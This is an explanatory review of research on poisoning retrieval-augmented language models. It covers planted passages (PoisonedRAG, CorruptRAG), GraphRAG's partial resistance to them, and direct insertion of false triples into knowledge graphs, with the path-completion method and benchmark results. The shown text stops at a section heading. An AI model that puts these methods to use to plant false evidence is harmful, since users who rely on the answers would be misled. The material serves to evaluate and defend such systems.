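# Planting False Facts in Knowledge Graphs That Language Models Use to Answer Questions

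## How language models answer from a knowledge graph, and how false facts get in

A knowledge graph stores facts as named relations between entities such as people, places and films. Wikidata, the free database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, is a public example, and many companies keep their own graphs. In recent years researchers have connected such graphs to large language models. A program searches the graph for the few facts relevant to a user's question and gives them to the model as evidence, and the model writes the answer. This is called knowledge-graph-based retrieval-augmented generation, or KG-RAG. It is meant to make the model less dependent on its parametric knowledge, which is what it retained from training. That knowledge goes out of date and has gaps that models tend to fill with made-up facts.

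Knowledge graphs suit question answering because people can update them one fact at a time and inspect the chain of facts behind an answer. The ease of updating also makes them vulnerable, because someone who can write to the graph, or to the texts a program builds it from, can add a false relation. The system may then fetch that relation and answer from it.

Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. Some expect a graph to limit the effect of planted falsehoods. Others think a graph is easier to corrupt than a collection of texts, since one short false fact can redirect a whole chain of inference. Some also hope that, as a final check, the model will reject claims that contradict its training. Much of the disagreement is about which facts a system retrieves and who could have added them.

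### One question and its path

The basic unit of a knowledge graph is the triple, a single fact written as (head entity, relation, tail entity). Take the question of which country the film *Manchester by the Sea* was shot in. Two triples are enough to answer it, and end to end they form a chain:

*Manchester by the Sea* → filmed in → Manchester, Massachusetts → contained in → United States

The film is the topic entity, the entity that the question names and where the search of the graph starts. Each step along the chain is a hop, so this is a two-hop question. The relation path is the sequence of relations without the places, here *filmed in* and then *contained in*. The same path works for any other film and can lead to a different country. A real system would fetch more than these two triples, perhaps the director, the cast and other facts about the town. Everything it fetches for one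 question is called the subgraph.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Safety*, use this film to show that one added edge can produce a false answer. The edge links Manchester to England and completes a second chain, from the film through Manchester and England to the United Kingdom. The system then answers "the United Kingdom". All the true triples are still in place, so the graph supports two answers, and nothing in the form of a bare triple shows which one is false.

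### How systems fetch their evidence

Every KG-RAG system has a retriever, which selects a subgraph, and a generator, the language model that writes the answer from it. The system first matches the names in the question to entities in the graph, a step that *Simple Is Effective* (Li, Miao and Li, 2024) calls entity linking. After that, designs differ in ways that determine which planted triples reach the model.

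RoG, which Luo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning on Graphs*, introduced, begins with a plan. A language model tuned on the graph reads the question and proposes three relation paths that might answer it. A search program then starts at the topic entity and collects every chain in the graph that follows one of those paths. All of these chains go back to the same tuned model, which picks the answers. In symbols, with q for the question, G for the graph, z for a relation path and a for the answer:

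P(a | q, G) = Σ_z P(a | q, z, G) · P(z | q)

The last factor, the probability of a plan, does not include the graph, G. The model plans from the question and what it learned in tuning about which relations the graph contains. An attacker's new triple therefore only has to fit a plan, not influence it. Luo and colleagues chose relation paths partly because relations change less often than entities, so an old plan can still find new facts. It can find a planted triple in the same way.

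Even when a graph contains no planted facts, the plan retrieves many wrong answers. For a question about the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series, RoG retrieved both Busch Stadium and Roger Dean Stadium, and the model had to choose. When the researchers skipped that choice and counted every retrieved endpoint as an answer, precision (the share of given answers that are right) fell from about 75% to 47% on one benchmark. So RoG's generator already filters out many wrong answers when no one has attacked the graph.

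Graph-constrained reasoning (GCR) prevents the model from describing a chain that is not in the graph. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, first list all chains of up to two hops from the topic entity and store them in a prefix tree, a structure that records which word fragments can follow which. A small tuned model then writes out a chain fragment by fragment, and at each step the program sets the probability of any fragment that does not continue a stored chain to zero. The small model produces ten chains, each with a proposed answer, and a second, general-purpose model uses them to produce the final answer. Without the second model, precision on the same benchmark dropped from 80% to 58%.

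The paper describes the result as reasoning with zero hallucination, which is correct in the narrow sense that every chain the small model writes is in the graph. Treating those chains as true requires assuming, as Luo and colleagues openly do, that facts in knowledge graphs have usually been verified. A planted triple enters the prefix tree along with all the others, and the constraint then guarantees only that the model quotes it accurately.

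*G-Retriever* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2024) retrieves by similarity, without a plan. It turns the question and the text of every entity and relation into vectors, lists of numbers that lie close together when the meanings are close, and looks for the nearest matches. The best entity gets a prize of k points, the next k − 1, and so on down to 1, and relations get prizes in the same way. The program then looks for the connected piece of the graph with the largest total prize minus a fixed penalty for each edge. In the settings for Freebase questions the penalty is 0.5, so a detour over three edges without prizes loses 1.5 points, which is worthwhile to reach an entity with a prize of 2 but not one with a prize of 1. The result can therefore include triples that resemble nothing in the question, because they connect parts of the graph that do. The generator receives this subgraph both as plain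 text and as a vector that summarises its structure.

On the WebQSP benchmark, He and colleagues cut the average graph from 1,371 entities to 18, and its text from about 100,600 tokens (word fragments) to 610. In a subgraph that small, one false triple is a noticeable part of what the model reads. *Towards a Learnable Retriever for Textual Graph Question Answering* (2026) still starts from the same connected subgraph, then refines it.

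SubgraphRAG, the system in *Simple Is Effective*, drops the requirement that the retrieved triples be connected. A small neural network separately estimates the probability that each triple is useful, based on the meaning of the question, the meanings of the triple's three parts, and its position relative to the topic entity. To encode position, the program marks the topic entity with 1 and every other entity with 0, then repeatedly replaces each entity's mark with the average of its neighbours' marks. It does this separately along and against the direction of the relations. The resulting marks show roughly how many hops each entity is from the topic entity. The highest-scoring triples go into the prompt as a list, and a language model without special tuning reasons over them. Li and colleagues can give triples far from the topic entity a probability of zero, which excludes a false fact far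 from the film but not one near it.

Other systems let the model explore the graph one hop at a time. In *Think-on-Graph* (2023), the language model finds the starting entity, looks at the relations attached to it and keeps the most promising few. It then does the same with the entities those relations lead to. After each round, according to *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (2025), the model judges whether it has enough knowledge to answer, and takes another hop if it does not. A planted triple has to get through the model's pruning at every hop, whereas RoG would collect it automatically once the plan matched. But a false fact that looks like a complete answer could end the search early. These repeated judgments take a lot of computation. Luo and colleagues, in the GCR paper, count 11.6 model calls and about 7,000 tokens per question for Think-on-Graph, against 2 calls and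 521 tokens for RoG.

A different approach translates the question into a formal database query. *LoSA* (Pokharel, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) studies a system of this type and illustrates it with a question about the daughter of the person who discovered radium. The system matches "radium" to an entity, recognises the relations *discoverer* and *child*, and composes a query. It takes its answer directly from whatever the database returns, so no model checks whether the returned fact is plausible. An agent, meaning a language model that can call outside tools, can send the same kind of query to a graph database, read the result, send another query and then write the answer itself. The model could then question a false fact, though the database still returns false matches in the same way as true ones.

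### Graphs that a model builds from text

So far the graph has existed before the system did. In GraphRAG, a language model makes it. *From Local to Global* (2024) introduced the method for broad questions about a whole collection of documents, such as what its main themes are, where fetching a handful of passages does not help much. (Many papers use "GraphRAG" for KG-RAG too, which causes some confusion.)

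*Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes the steps. The program cuts the documents into chunks, and a model extracts entities, relations and claims from each chunk to form the graph. The Leiden algorithm, a clustering method, divides the graph into communities of closely connected entities, and the program summarizes each community, working from the bottom up. When a question arrives, the program shuffles the summaries and splits them into chunks, a model rates how helpful each chunk is, and the selected chunks go into the final answer.

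A model therefore rewrites the material at least twice between the source text and the answer. To affect the answer, a false sentence must be extracted as a relation, and in the community version it must also remain in a summary that mixes it with its neighbours. Once extracted, it has the same form in the graph as relations from reliable documents.

### Who can write to the graph

Open graphs are the most exposed to false facts. Zhao and colleagues argue that because users can edit Wikidata, inserting false triples unnoticed takes little effort. Pokharel and colleagues assert that coordinated misinformation campaigns have already targeted Wikidata with false facts about political figures and controversial events, but their footnote leads to a list of political editing incidents involving Wikipedia articles. Those incidents make similar behaviour on Wikidata plausible but do not document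 it. The attack experiments in *RAG Safety* do not provide that evidence either, since Zhao and colleagues altered prepared extracts of a graph rather than a live public one.

A company's internal graph can be changed only by employees and contractors with the right permissions, anyone who gets into their accounts, and programs that import data automatically. If many departments share one database, a person with a legitimate reason to edit product records may also be able to change facts that another team's question-answering system relies on. You cannot tell from a false triple itself whether someone planted it or a bad import added it. Zhao and colleagues note that internally curated graphs also pick up errors because automatic extraction is noisy and entity linking confuses things with similar names.

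An attacker can plant a false relation in a GraphRAG graph without editing the graph directly. If they can get a document into the collection before indexing, by editing a web page that the system crawls or uploading a file to a shared folder, the extraction model can write the false relation. The attacker has less control this way than when editing the graph, because the extraction model decides which relations to record and under what names. Passage poisoning also adds misleading texts to a collection, but there the system retrieves passages from the collection directly.

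Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker can read the graph and add to it, and knows which question to target but not its correct answer. The attacker cannot see the retriever, the generator, the prompts or the system's replies, which security researchers call a black-box setting. The attacker can only insert a limited number of triples per question, and must build them from entities and relations already in the graph, because a newly invented entity would be easier to spot.

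The black-box setting somewhat favors the attacker. Zhao and colleagues use the published RoG model to guess which relation paths a system will follow, and RoG is also one of the four systems they attack. They defend this by noting that the attacker never queries or observes the deployed system. That defense is fair for a company that runs a public model unchanged, but the setup is less informative about a company that has tuned a private model on a private graph.

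Pokharel and colleagues also forbid new entities and relations, but their attacker deletes true triples. Zhao and colleagues had ruled out deletion, saying that many real graphs, including Wikidata, require additional permissions for it. Both groups have Wikidata in mind and call their assumptions realistic. Whether an attack is feasible therefore depends on the graph's permissions, and it helps to check what each study lets its attacker do before comparing results.

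### Benchmarks and what the scores mean

Most of the experiments use two sets of questions, WebQuestionsSP (WebQSP) and Complex WebQuestions (CWQ). The answers to both come from Freebase, a collaboratively built graph. In the RoG paper, Luo and colleagues count around 88 million entities, 20 thousand relations and 126 million triples in Freebase. The WebQSP test set has 1,628 questions, of which about two thirds need one hop and the rest need two. The CWQ test set has 3,531 questions, and roughly a fifth of them need three hops or more.

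Researchers usually search a prepared extract of Freebase for each question instead of the whole graph. Each extract holds the triples within a certain distance of the topic entity, a little over 4,200 on average. The datasets also already label the topic entity. An attack on these extracts therefore skips entity linking and starts with the false triple in the right neighbourhood, so the test is cleaner and somewhat easier for the attacker than a test on a full system.

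Scoring needs some care, because a question can have several correct answers and a system can give several. In WebQSP only about half of the questions have a single correct answer, and 12% have ten or more. Three measures recur:

- Hit counts a question as answered if at least one correct answer appears anywhere in the system's list.
- First-answer accuracy, which papers call Hits@1, looks only at the top of the list.
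- Exact match requires the system's list to be the same as the set of correct answers, with nothing missing and nothing extra.

Suppose a system answers four questions as follows.

| Correct answers | System's list | Hit | First answer | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | United States | yes | yes | yes |
| Spanish, Aymara | Spanish | yes | yes | no |
| Busch Stadium | Roger Dean Stadium, Busch Stadium | yes | no | no |
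| Euro | French franc | no | no | no |

The same four replies score 75% on hit, 50% on first-answer accuracy and 25% on exact match. Many papers also report F1, which gives partial credit by combining precision with recall (the share of correct answers that the system found). The four replies score 58% on F1.

An attack changes these numbers by very different amounts. If a planted triple makes the system add the United Kingdom after the United States in the first row, the response still counts as a hit and its first answer is still correct, but it is no longer an exact match. A large fall in exact match can therefore mean that systems are adding a false answer next to the right one, while a fall in hit means that the right one has disappeared. None of the three measures whether the wrong answer was the one the attacker wanted. Studies measure this with the attack success rate, the share of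 attacked questions that get the target answer, but they do not all score it in the same way.

Papers use metric labels inconsistently. The RoG paper reports 85.7% on WebQSP as Hits@1, while Luo and colleagues list the same figure as hit in the GCR paper. When Zhao and colleagues ran RoG on the unaltered graph, they measured 85.9% for hit and 79.6% for first-answer accuracy, so the original figure looks like a hit rate. Because the two measures differ by about six points here, comparing an attacked score under one with a clean score under the other can make an attack seem stronger or weaker than it was.

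A more basic problem with using right answers as evidence about the graph is that the model can often produce them from parametric knowledge alone. In the GCR paper's comparison, ChatGPT without a graph gets a hit on 59% of WebQSP questions, against 93% for GCR with ChatGPT as its second model. *GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the currency of the country whose capital is Paris. A system that answers "euro" may have followed the graph or ignored it. To separate the two, *GRACE* introduces a newer test set built on Wikidata, with 4,028 questions that each come with five versions of the evidence. One version changes euro to French franc in the graph and keeps the question and answer options the same.

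## Planted passages, and the case that a graph blunts them

Most systems that retrieve evidence for a language model split texts into passages, find the few closest to the question and give those to the model, without using a graph. Researchers first worked out how to plant false evidence in these systems. The view that a graph offers protection comes largely from later tests of the same attacks on GraphRAG.

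### How a planted passage works

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025), first posted in February 2024, presents what it calls the first attack of this kind. Later studies still use it as their baseline. The attacker picks a question and a false target answer, then adds a few texts to the collection without being able to read the collection or query the model. In the paper's example, the question is who runs OpenAI and the target answer is Tim Cook of Apple.

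Let D be the collection, Γ the planted texts, E(Q, D ∪ Γ) the passages that the system retrieves for question Q, and R the target answer. For M attacked questions, the attacker wants the Γ that maximises

(1/M) Σ_i 1[ LLM(Q_i, E(Q_i, D ∪ Γ)) = R_i ]

where the bracket counts 1 if the model gives the target answer and 0 otherwise. This is the attack success rate written as a formula. Solving it directly is very hard, so Zou and colleagues derive two conditions from it that a planted text should meet. The retrieval condition is that the text must be among the passages the system fetches for the question. The generation condition is that a model reading only this text should give the target answer.

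These conditions can conflict. A copy of the question is easy to retrieve but contains no answer, while a convincing false news item may not resemble the question enough to be retrieved. Zou and colleagues therefore build each text from two parts. A language model writes the first part, a false statement of about 30 words, and the attacker has it rewritten until a test model gives the target answer. This took between one and three attempts on average. The second part only has to make the text resemble the question, and in the simplest version it is the question itself.

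They tested the attack on three benchmarks, with collections of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts and 100 target questions each, and planted five texts per question. With PaLM 2 as the generator, the attack success rate was 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO. Across eight models, the rate stayed between 88% and 99%. An attack counted as successful if the target answer appeared anywhere in the model's reply, which slightly overstates the success rate. When the researchers read the replies themselves, the rate for GPT-4 on Natural Questions dropped from 97% to 92%. An attacker who knew the retriever's parameters and could tune the texts to it did about as well as one who didn't. All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current models.

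Both the question and the false statement in the planted text mattered on Natural Questions. The retriever always fetched copies of the question alone, but they produced the target answer only 3% of the time. The false statement alone produced it 69% of the time, because the retriever found only about half of the copies. On HotpotQA, the false statement alone succeeded every time, so the added question was unnecessary.

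The high success rates also depend on the attacker planting five texts per question, as many as the system retrieved. On Natural Questions, about 96% of the retrieved passages were planted, so the model rarely saw any true evidence. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer.

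Later attacks need fewer texts. Chang, Li and colleagues, in *One Shot Dominance*, plant a single document and target complex questions as well as simple ones. *Practical Poisoning Attacks* proposes an attack called CorruptRAG. When Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KEPo*, compared it with PoisonedRAG on ordinary passage retrieval, both reached about 80%, CorruptRAG with one text per question and PoisonedRAG with five. The CorruptRAG text was longer, at around 100 words, so the reduction in words is smaller than the reduction in texts.

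### One planted passage inside GraphRAG

In GraphRAG, a planted passage must pass through more steps before it can affect an answer. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *GraphRAG under Fire* with the question of how to mitigate the Stuxnet malware. The true answer takes two hops: Stuxnet uses DLL injection, a technique that makes a running program load foreign code, and DLL injection is mitigated by security software that blocks suspicious behaviour on the computer. The planted passage repeats the question and claims that the remedy is network intrusion prevention and user training.

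Ordinary passage retrieval favors this text. It begins with the user's own words, so it ranks high and reaches the model unchanged. The true answer may be spread over two passages, and the one about mitigating DLL injection may not mention Stuxnet.

In GraphRAG, the extraction model processes the passage first. The repeated question contains no factual claim, so it adds no relation to the graph, and the attacker loses the text meant to get the passage retrieved. The false claim may become two relations, one linking Stuxnet to each supposed remedy, but the model may also omit details. Liang and colleagues report that when true and planted statements appear in the same stretch of text, the model tends to write the accurate description.

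Next, the system merges all mentions of Stuxnet into one entity, so the false relations join the information from legitimate documents, including the link to DLL injection.

At retrieval, the system selects the entities whose descriptions are closest to the question and collects their relations. It ranks relations between two selected entities first, then those with only one, and within each group it favours entities with many connections. DLL injection probably has many, because other malware uses it too. If only the planted passage mentions user training as an entity, it has almost none, so its relation ranks low and may never reach the generator.

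Each step of this argument is plausible, but how well it holds depends on the case. Extraction can compare a planted statement with a true one only if both are in the same chunk, and a planted web page may well fill a chunk of its own. Merging helps only if genuine documents contain enough information about the entity. The preference for well-connected entities works against an obscure false answer, but it could favour a famous one. In the film example, the United Kingdom would have far more connections than the small Massachusetts town on the true path.

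A planted passage can also reach the model word for word if the system selects it, because GraphRAG gives the generator relevant source text along with entities, relations and summaries. In their tests, Liang and colleagues set aside half of a 3,000-token context for source text.

### How far the older attacks fall

Liang and colleagues ran PoisonedRAG against ordinary passage retrieval, GraphRAG and LightRAG, a lighter system that also builds a graph from texts. They used about 300 questions in each of four subject areas, five planted texts of up to 30 tokens per question, and GPT-4o-mini as the model for the two graph systems. MuSiQue is a public set of multi-hop questions, and the researchers assembled the other three sets themselves. The attack success rates were:

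| Questions | Passage retrieval | GraphRAG | LightRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 88.4% | 57.6% | 59.6% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 61.9% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 56.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 63.2% |

The attack weakened in every row, by between 10 and 34 percentage points. It still succeeded on more than half of the questions everywhere.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring. In this comparison Liang and colleagues count any wrong answer as a success for the attacker, including ordinary mistakes. They also generated the questions by following chains in a graph that GraphRAG had built from the clean texts, so GraphRAG already has the path to the right answer. Passage retrieval has to find and combine the facts itself, and probably makes more mistakes even without an attack. The paper later reports the same four PoisonedRAG figures for GraphRAG in a table of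 targeted attacks, where only the attacker's chosen answer should count. The figures would match only if every wrong answer were the chosen one, which would be surprising.

The differences between subjects do not clearly support the explanation about well-connected entities either. The medical graph has the most relations per entity of the four, yet the attack's success fell least there when it was used on GraphRAG. Four datasets are too few to settle this, and there is better evidence for the explanation. In the attack that Liang and colleagues designed for GraphRAG, giving the false entity a few extra connections raised success considerably.

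Chen and colleagues provide a stricter test. GPT-4o judged whether each reply supported the target answer, and a reply that also contained conflicting content did not count. They used questions about little-known old fiction, questions about cancer guidelines, and MuSiQue. Two of the graph systems ran in two modes. Local search starts from entities close to the question, while global search ranks communities by their summaries. HippoRAG 2, another graph-based system, has a single mode. Averaged over the three datasets, the attack success rates were:

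| System | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Passage retrieval | 79.8% | 79.9% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 40.1% | 54.1% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 10.7% | 18.7% |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1% | 57.8% |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2% | 42.3% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6% | 52.4% |

Chen and colleagues also report a success rate for only the questions that the system answered correctly without an attack. PoisonedRAG's rate fell from 78.3% with passage retrieval to 31.5% with GraphRAG's local search and 8.3% with its global search. Ordinary mistakes therefore cannot explain the fall, so this is the best evidence that building a graph weakens attacks written for passages.

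They attribute this to the planted facts forming small clusters with few links to the rest of the graph. Global search ranks whole communities, so a tiny cluster is unlikely to rank above large ones built from genuine documents. But to save money, Chen and colleagues tested a simplified version of GraphRAG that keeps only the top-ranked communities instead of working through the summaries in batches. They expect the two methods to perform similarly on small datasets, but the very low global search figures come from the simplified one.

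The strict judging probably lowers the figures for long answers as well. One question in the cancer set asks for the main ways to diagnose rectal cancer, and the correct answer lists six tests. If a reply added the attacker's false recommendation to those six, the judge could count the attack as a failure, although a patient might still act on the false advice. This may help explain why PoisonedRAG's success rate with GraphRAG's local search was only 15.2% on the cancer questions, against 58.9% on the medical questions of Liang and colleagues. The two sets also use different material, one the prose of clinical guidelines and the other template sentences that list diseases, symptoms and drugs. On MuSiQue the two studies' results are much closer, at 53.6% and 57.6%.

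### False documents without an attacker

The explanations so far assume that turning text into a graph helps the model deal with false statements. Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, tested something close to this without modelling an attacker. They used a benchmark that supplies documents for each question, some irrelevant or factually wrong, and fixed the number at five per question. In the baseline, the model read the documents directly, while in the graph versions GPT-4o-mini first turned them into a small graph for that question.

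The graph helped when the model had to combine information from several documents. When 40% of the documents were irrelevant, GPT-3.5 answered 34% of such questions correctly from the documents and up to 78% from the graph. GPT-4o-mini rose only from 80% to at most 83%. On simpler questions with irrelevant documents, GPT-4o-mini did better with a graph only at the lowest noise level. So a graph can make relevant facts easier to find, especially for a weaker model.

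False documents gave a very different result. GPT-4o-mini answered 96% of the questions correctly without any documents and 71% when it read documents with factual errors. None of the four graph versions scored above 35%, and one scored zero.

The most useful comparison uses nearly the same instructions for the documents and the graph. Both prompts included a warning that the material might contain errors and an instruction to report them and give the correct answer. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 71% with the documents and 11% with the graph, and it reported an error in 77% of cases with the documents and 16% with the graph. Judging by the percentages, the test probably had only about 100 questions, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

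Among the graph versions, the instructions had a large effect. The version that told the model to use only the supplied evidence scored zero. The version that let the model combine that evidence with what it had learned in training scored 35%, and it reported errors in every case. That detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same instructions produce false alarms on accurate documents. With GPT-3.5, the combined version scored 24%, which is still poor but better than the 9% from reading the documents.

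I expect extraction to cause some of the damage, because it can remove the details and awkward wording that make a false document look suspicious.

Amamou and colleagues did not test this separately. Each of their graphs also contains facts from only five documents, so a false relation does not have to compete with a large collection of others, which is part of the protection a large graph might give. The experiment therefore does little to show whether a planted text would be retrieved. It does show that once false content is in the evidence, putting it in graph form can make the answer worse.

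### Attacks written for another kind of system

PoisonedRAG fails on GraphRAG largely because Zou and colleagues designed it for a retriever that compares questions with passages. Half of its method is meant to make planted passages rank high in that comparison, which GraphRAG mostly replaces with a different one. An attacker who knows this can write different texts.

The CorruptRAG results already suggest this. CorruptRAG was also designed for passage retrieval, yet it beat PoisonedRAG on every graph system that Chen and colleagues tested, using one planted text instead of five. On LightRAG's local search it reached 57.8%, against 33.1% for PoisonedRAG. Chen and colleagues had to rebuild CorruptRAG from its published description and lengthened its texts, which may have given the extraction model more to turn into relations. Even so, switching to another attack not designed for graphs removed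 much of LightRAG's apparent protection.

Attacks designed for GraphRAG do better still. The one by Liang and colleagues reached 89% on the MuSiQue questions, compared with 58% for PoisonedRAG. Zou and colleagues justify testing with a retriever the attacker knows by citing Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that security should not depend on keeping the method secret. By that standard, the low PoisonedRAG scores show only how GraphRAG handles an attacker who has not adapted to it. They are still useful to a company worried about misleading web pages written for ordinary retrieval systems, since those pages may do less harm after extraction into a graph.

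None of this protection applies when the attacker can edit the graph itself. A planted triple skips extraction, which could otherwise drop or reword it. A preference for well-connected entities may not exclude it either, since a system like RoG takes every chain that fits its plan, however few connections the entities have.

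## Planting false triples directly in a finished graph

An attacker who edits the graph directly chooses the exact head, relation and tail of the false fact. Zhao and colleagues argue that a few such facts can do a lot of damage, because the conclusions that follow from a graph depend on how its facts connect.

A triple is also hard to judge because it has no date, style or argument that might look wrong. A database could store who added each fact and when, but the model may never see that record. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) planted false entries in a production graph of software code with about 42 million nodes, and the query results the models received did not show where entries came from.

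These are reasons to expect trouble, and *RAG Safety* is the main attempt to measure it. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues cite the study as a March 2026 article in the journal *Information Fusion*, but the figures below come from the July 2025 preprint.

### How the attack completes a path

The attack starts with choosing wrong answers. Over several rounds, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 generate false but plausible answers and loosely matched the names to entities in the graph, until they had five target answers per question. Each target should be the right type of answer for the question. If the answer should be a country and the planted triple leads to a person, the triple may well reach the model, but the model probably won't use it.

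Next the attacker has to guess where in the graph the system will look. General-purpose models are poor at this because they don't know which relations a particular graph contains, so Zhao and colleagues used the planning model from RoG. It writes a relation path one relation at a time. With q for the question and w = (r₁, …, r_l) for the path, the probability of the whole path is

P(w | q) = Π_i P(r_i | r₁, …, r_{i−1}, q)

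Training raises this probability for the shortest paths that connect a question's topic entity to its correct answer. The model learns which paths usually lead to the answers for a certain kind of question, so it can propose paths for a new question without being given the answer.

In the last step, the program builds the false chain. It starts at the topic entity and follows genuine triples for every relation in the path except the final one, r_l. From each entity e that it reaches, it can add the triple (e, r_l, â), where â is a target answer. For the film *Manchester by the Sea* and the path *filmed in*, *contained in*, it would follow the true relation to Manchester, Massachusetts, and then add a false triple that places the town in the United Kingdom.

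Most WebQSP questions need only one hop, and for these the attack attaches the false answer directly to the topic entity. CWQ is therefore the real test of whether one edge can redirect a long inference, because most of its questions need at least two hops.

When the graph has no entity at the end of the shortened path, or too few, the program picks a random entity from the graph as a bridge. It then adds two triples, one from the topic entity to the bridge and one from the bridge to the false answer. If the graph didn't record where the film was shot, for example, the attack would invent a location and place it in the United Kingdom. This requires twice as many triples per chain, and both hops are false.

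Zhao and colleagues allowed the attacker four triples for each target answer, so up to 20 per question. Under the limits described earlier, the attacker also cannot delete anything, add new entities or relations, or see the system's replies.

### The languages of Chile

One benchmark question asks which language people speak in the place that appointed Michelle Bachelet, the former president of Chile, to a government post. The answer key lists Spanish, Aymara, Mapudungun, Rapa Nui and Puquina. On the unaltered graph, RoG retrieved one chain, from Bachelet through her nationality to Chile and on to Spanish, and answered "Spanish". The attack's target answers were Portuguese, Italian, French, German and Dutch.

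After the attack, RoG retrieved seven chains:

- Bachelet → nationality → Germany → languages spoken → German
- Bachelet → nationality → Chile → languages spoken → Italian
- Bachelet → nationality → Chile → languages spoken → Spanish
- Bachelet → nationality → Chile → official language → Portuguese, and three more like it that end in French, German and Dutch

It now answered Italian, German, French and Spanish, in that order.

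Most of the false chains follow the main method, with a true hop to Chile and then a false one. The chain through Germany looks like a bridge. The graph presumably already listed German as a language of Germany, so a single false triple about Bachelet's nationality would have completed the chain. Zhao and colleagues choose their bridges at random, which would seldom produce one that fits this well.

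The scores for this question help explain the overall results. RoG gets a hit both before and after the attack because Spanish is in both lists, but its first answer goes from right to wrong. Exact match was already zero because RoG had missed four of the five languages, so the attack can't lower it. Precision falls from 100% to 25%, recall stays at 20%, and F1 drops from 33% to 22%.

The planted triples also don't contradict the true one, because a country can have several languages. A model that treated all seven chains as true should list all six of their languages. RoG left out Portuguese and Dutch, and it isn't clear why.

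### What happened to the four systems

Zhao and colleagues attacked every question in both test sets. Twenty triples make up about half a percent of the average extract. As a control, they took true triples about the topic entity, replaced the other entity in each with a random one, and added 20 of the altered triples per question. RoG and G-Retriever used their own tuned models, while GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the final answers for GCR and SubgraphRAG. G-Retriever has no CWQ results because processing that set would have taken over 100 hours.

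Each cell gives the score in percent on the unaltered graph, after the random edits, and after the attack.

| System | Questions | Hit | First answer | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | WebQSP | 85.9 / 84.5 / 75.6 | 79.6 / 77.3 / 48.5 | 45.8 / 40.9 / 8.9 | 70.3 / 67.4 / 38.1 |
| RoG | CWQ | 64.9 / 56.4 / 48.0 | 56.9 / 52.0 / 40.0 | 47.2 / 42.9 / 26.7 | 54.9 / 49.8 / 36.5 |
| GCR | WebQSP | 89.8 / 88.7 / 85.8 | 78.5 / 78.0 / 69.1 | 44.3 / 44.0 / 34.5 | 71.1 / 70.1 / 63.9 |
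| GCR | CWQ | 62.5 / 60.0 / 57.5 | 53.0 / 51.2 / 47.4 | 36.8 / 35.2 / 31.4 | 52.3 / 50.0 / 46.9 |
| G-Retriever | WebQSP | 72.4 / 72.1 / 67.4 | 64.5 / 64.3 / 59.6 | 31.9 / 31.6 / 25.9 | 52.4 / 52.2 / 46.3 |
| SubgraphRAG | WebQSP | 80.3 / 79.7 / 76.0 | 76.7 / 76.3 / 66.2 | 51.3 / 49.7 / 27.5 | 66.9 / 66.1 / 50.2 |
| SubgraphRAG | CWQ | 56.6 / 54.1 / 50.9 | 53.9 / 51.5 / 46.3 | 41.6 / 39.5 / 32.9 | 49.7 / 47.4 / 41.8 |

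The attack lowered every score, and always by more than the random edits did. RoG suffered by far the most. (The text of the preprint gives SubgraphRAG's relative loss of exact match as 65% on WebQSP and 34% on CWQ. The results table, which the figures here follow, works out at 46% and 21%.)

The measured damage to RoG depends heavily on the metric. On WebQSP, its exact match fell from 45.8% to 8.9%, but the share of questions for which it gave at least one correct answer fell only from 85.9% to 75.6%. Out of 1,628 questions, about 600 fewer got a fully correct list of answers, but only about 170 more got no correct answer. Precision fell from 74% to 34% and recall only from 76% to 64%, so RoG still found most of the true answers it had found before but mixed them with false ones.

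Zhao and colleagues describe the fall in exact match as flipping correct predictions, and say that the attack corrupted about 81% of the questions RoG had answered correctly. This figure counts a list of answers as corrupted even if the only change is one added false item. Their formal definition of the attacker's goal is stricter, because it requires a reply with no correct answer. By that definition, the attack gained about 10 percentage points on RoG and between 4 and 5 on the other three systems, all on WebQSP.

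A false answer can still do a lot of harm when it appears next to a true one. Someone who reads that people in Chile speak Italian, German, French and Spanish cannot tell which is right. If an application shows only the first answer, the relevant figure is RoG's fall from 79.6% to 48.5%, or about three more wrong answers in every ten questions.

The pattern is weaker in SubgraphRAG and GCR. SubgraphRAG lost about 19 points of precision on WebQSP and 6 of recall, so it too mostly added false answers. GCR lost 8 points of precision and 5 of recall on WebQSP, and just over 5 of each on CWQ. GCR's second model chooses among proposed answers, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that separating proposing from choosing protects GCR.

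They also conclude that WebQSP is the more vulnerable benchmark, partly because the systems score lower on CWQ to begin with, which leaves less room for a drop. This holds for first answers, exact match and F1, but not for hits. RoG, GCR and SubgraphRAG all lost more hits on CWQ than on WebQSP, and RoG lost 17 points on CWQ against 10 on WebQSP. Nearly half of the WebQSP questions have several correct answers, so a system can easily keep one of them even if the rest of its list gets worse. On CWQ, where 71% of the questions have a single answer, an error is more likely to remove the only correct one.

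On CWQ, the random edits alone lowered RoG's hit score by 8.6 points, half as much as the attack did. The share was similar for GCR and a little lower for SubgraphRAG. A good part of the lost answers on multi-hop questions may therefore come from clutter around the topic entity and not depend on a clever choice of target or path. The random edits did much less harm on WebQSP.

The control also differs from the attack in two ways. A random replacement is usually of the wrong type, such as a person where the relation calls for a town, and it usually isn't at the end of a likely path. An experiment with right-type answers attached to irrelevant relations would show which difference matters more.

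### How often the target answers came through

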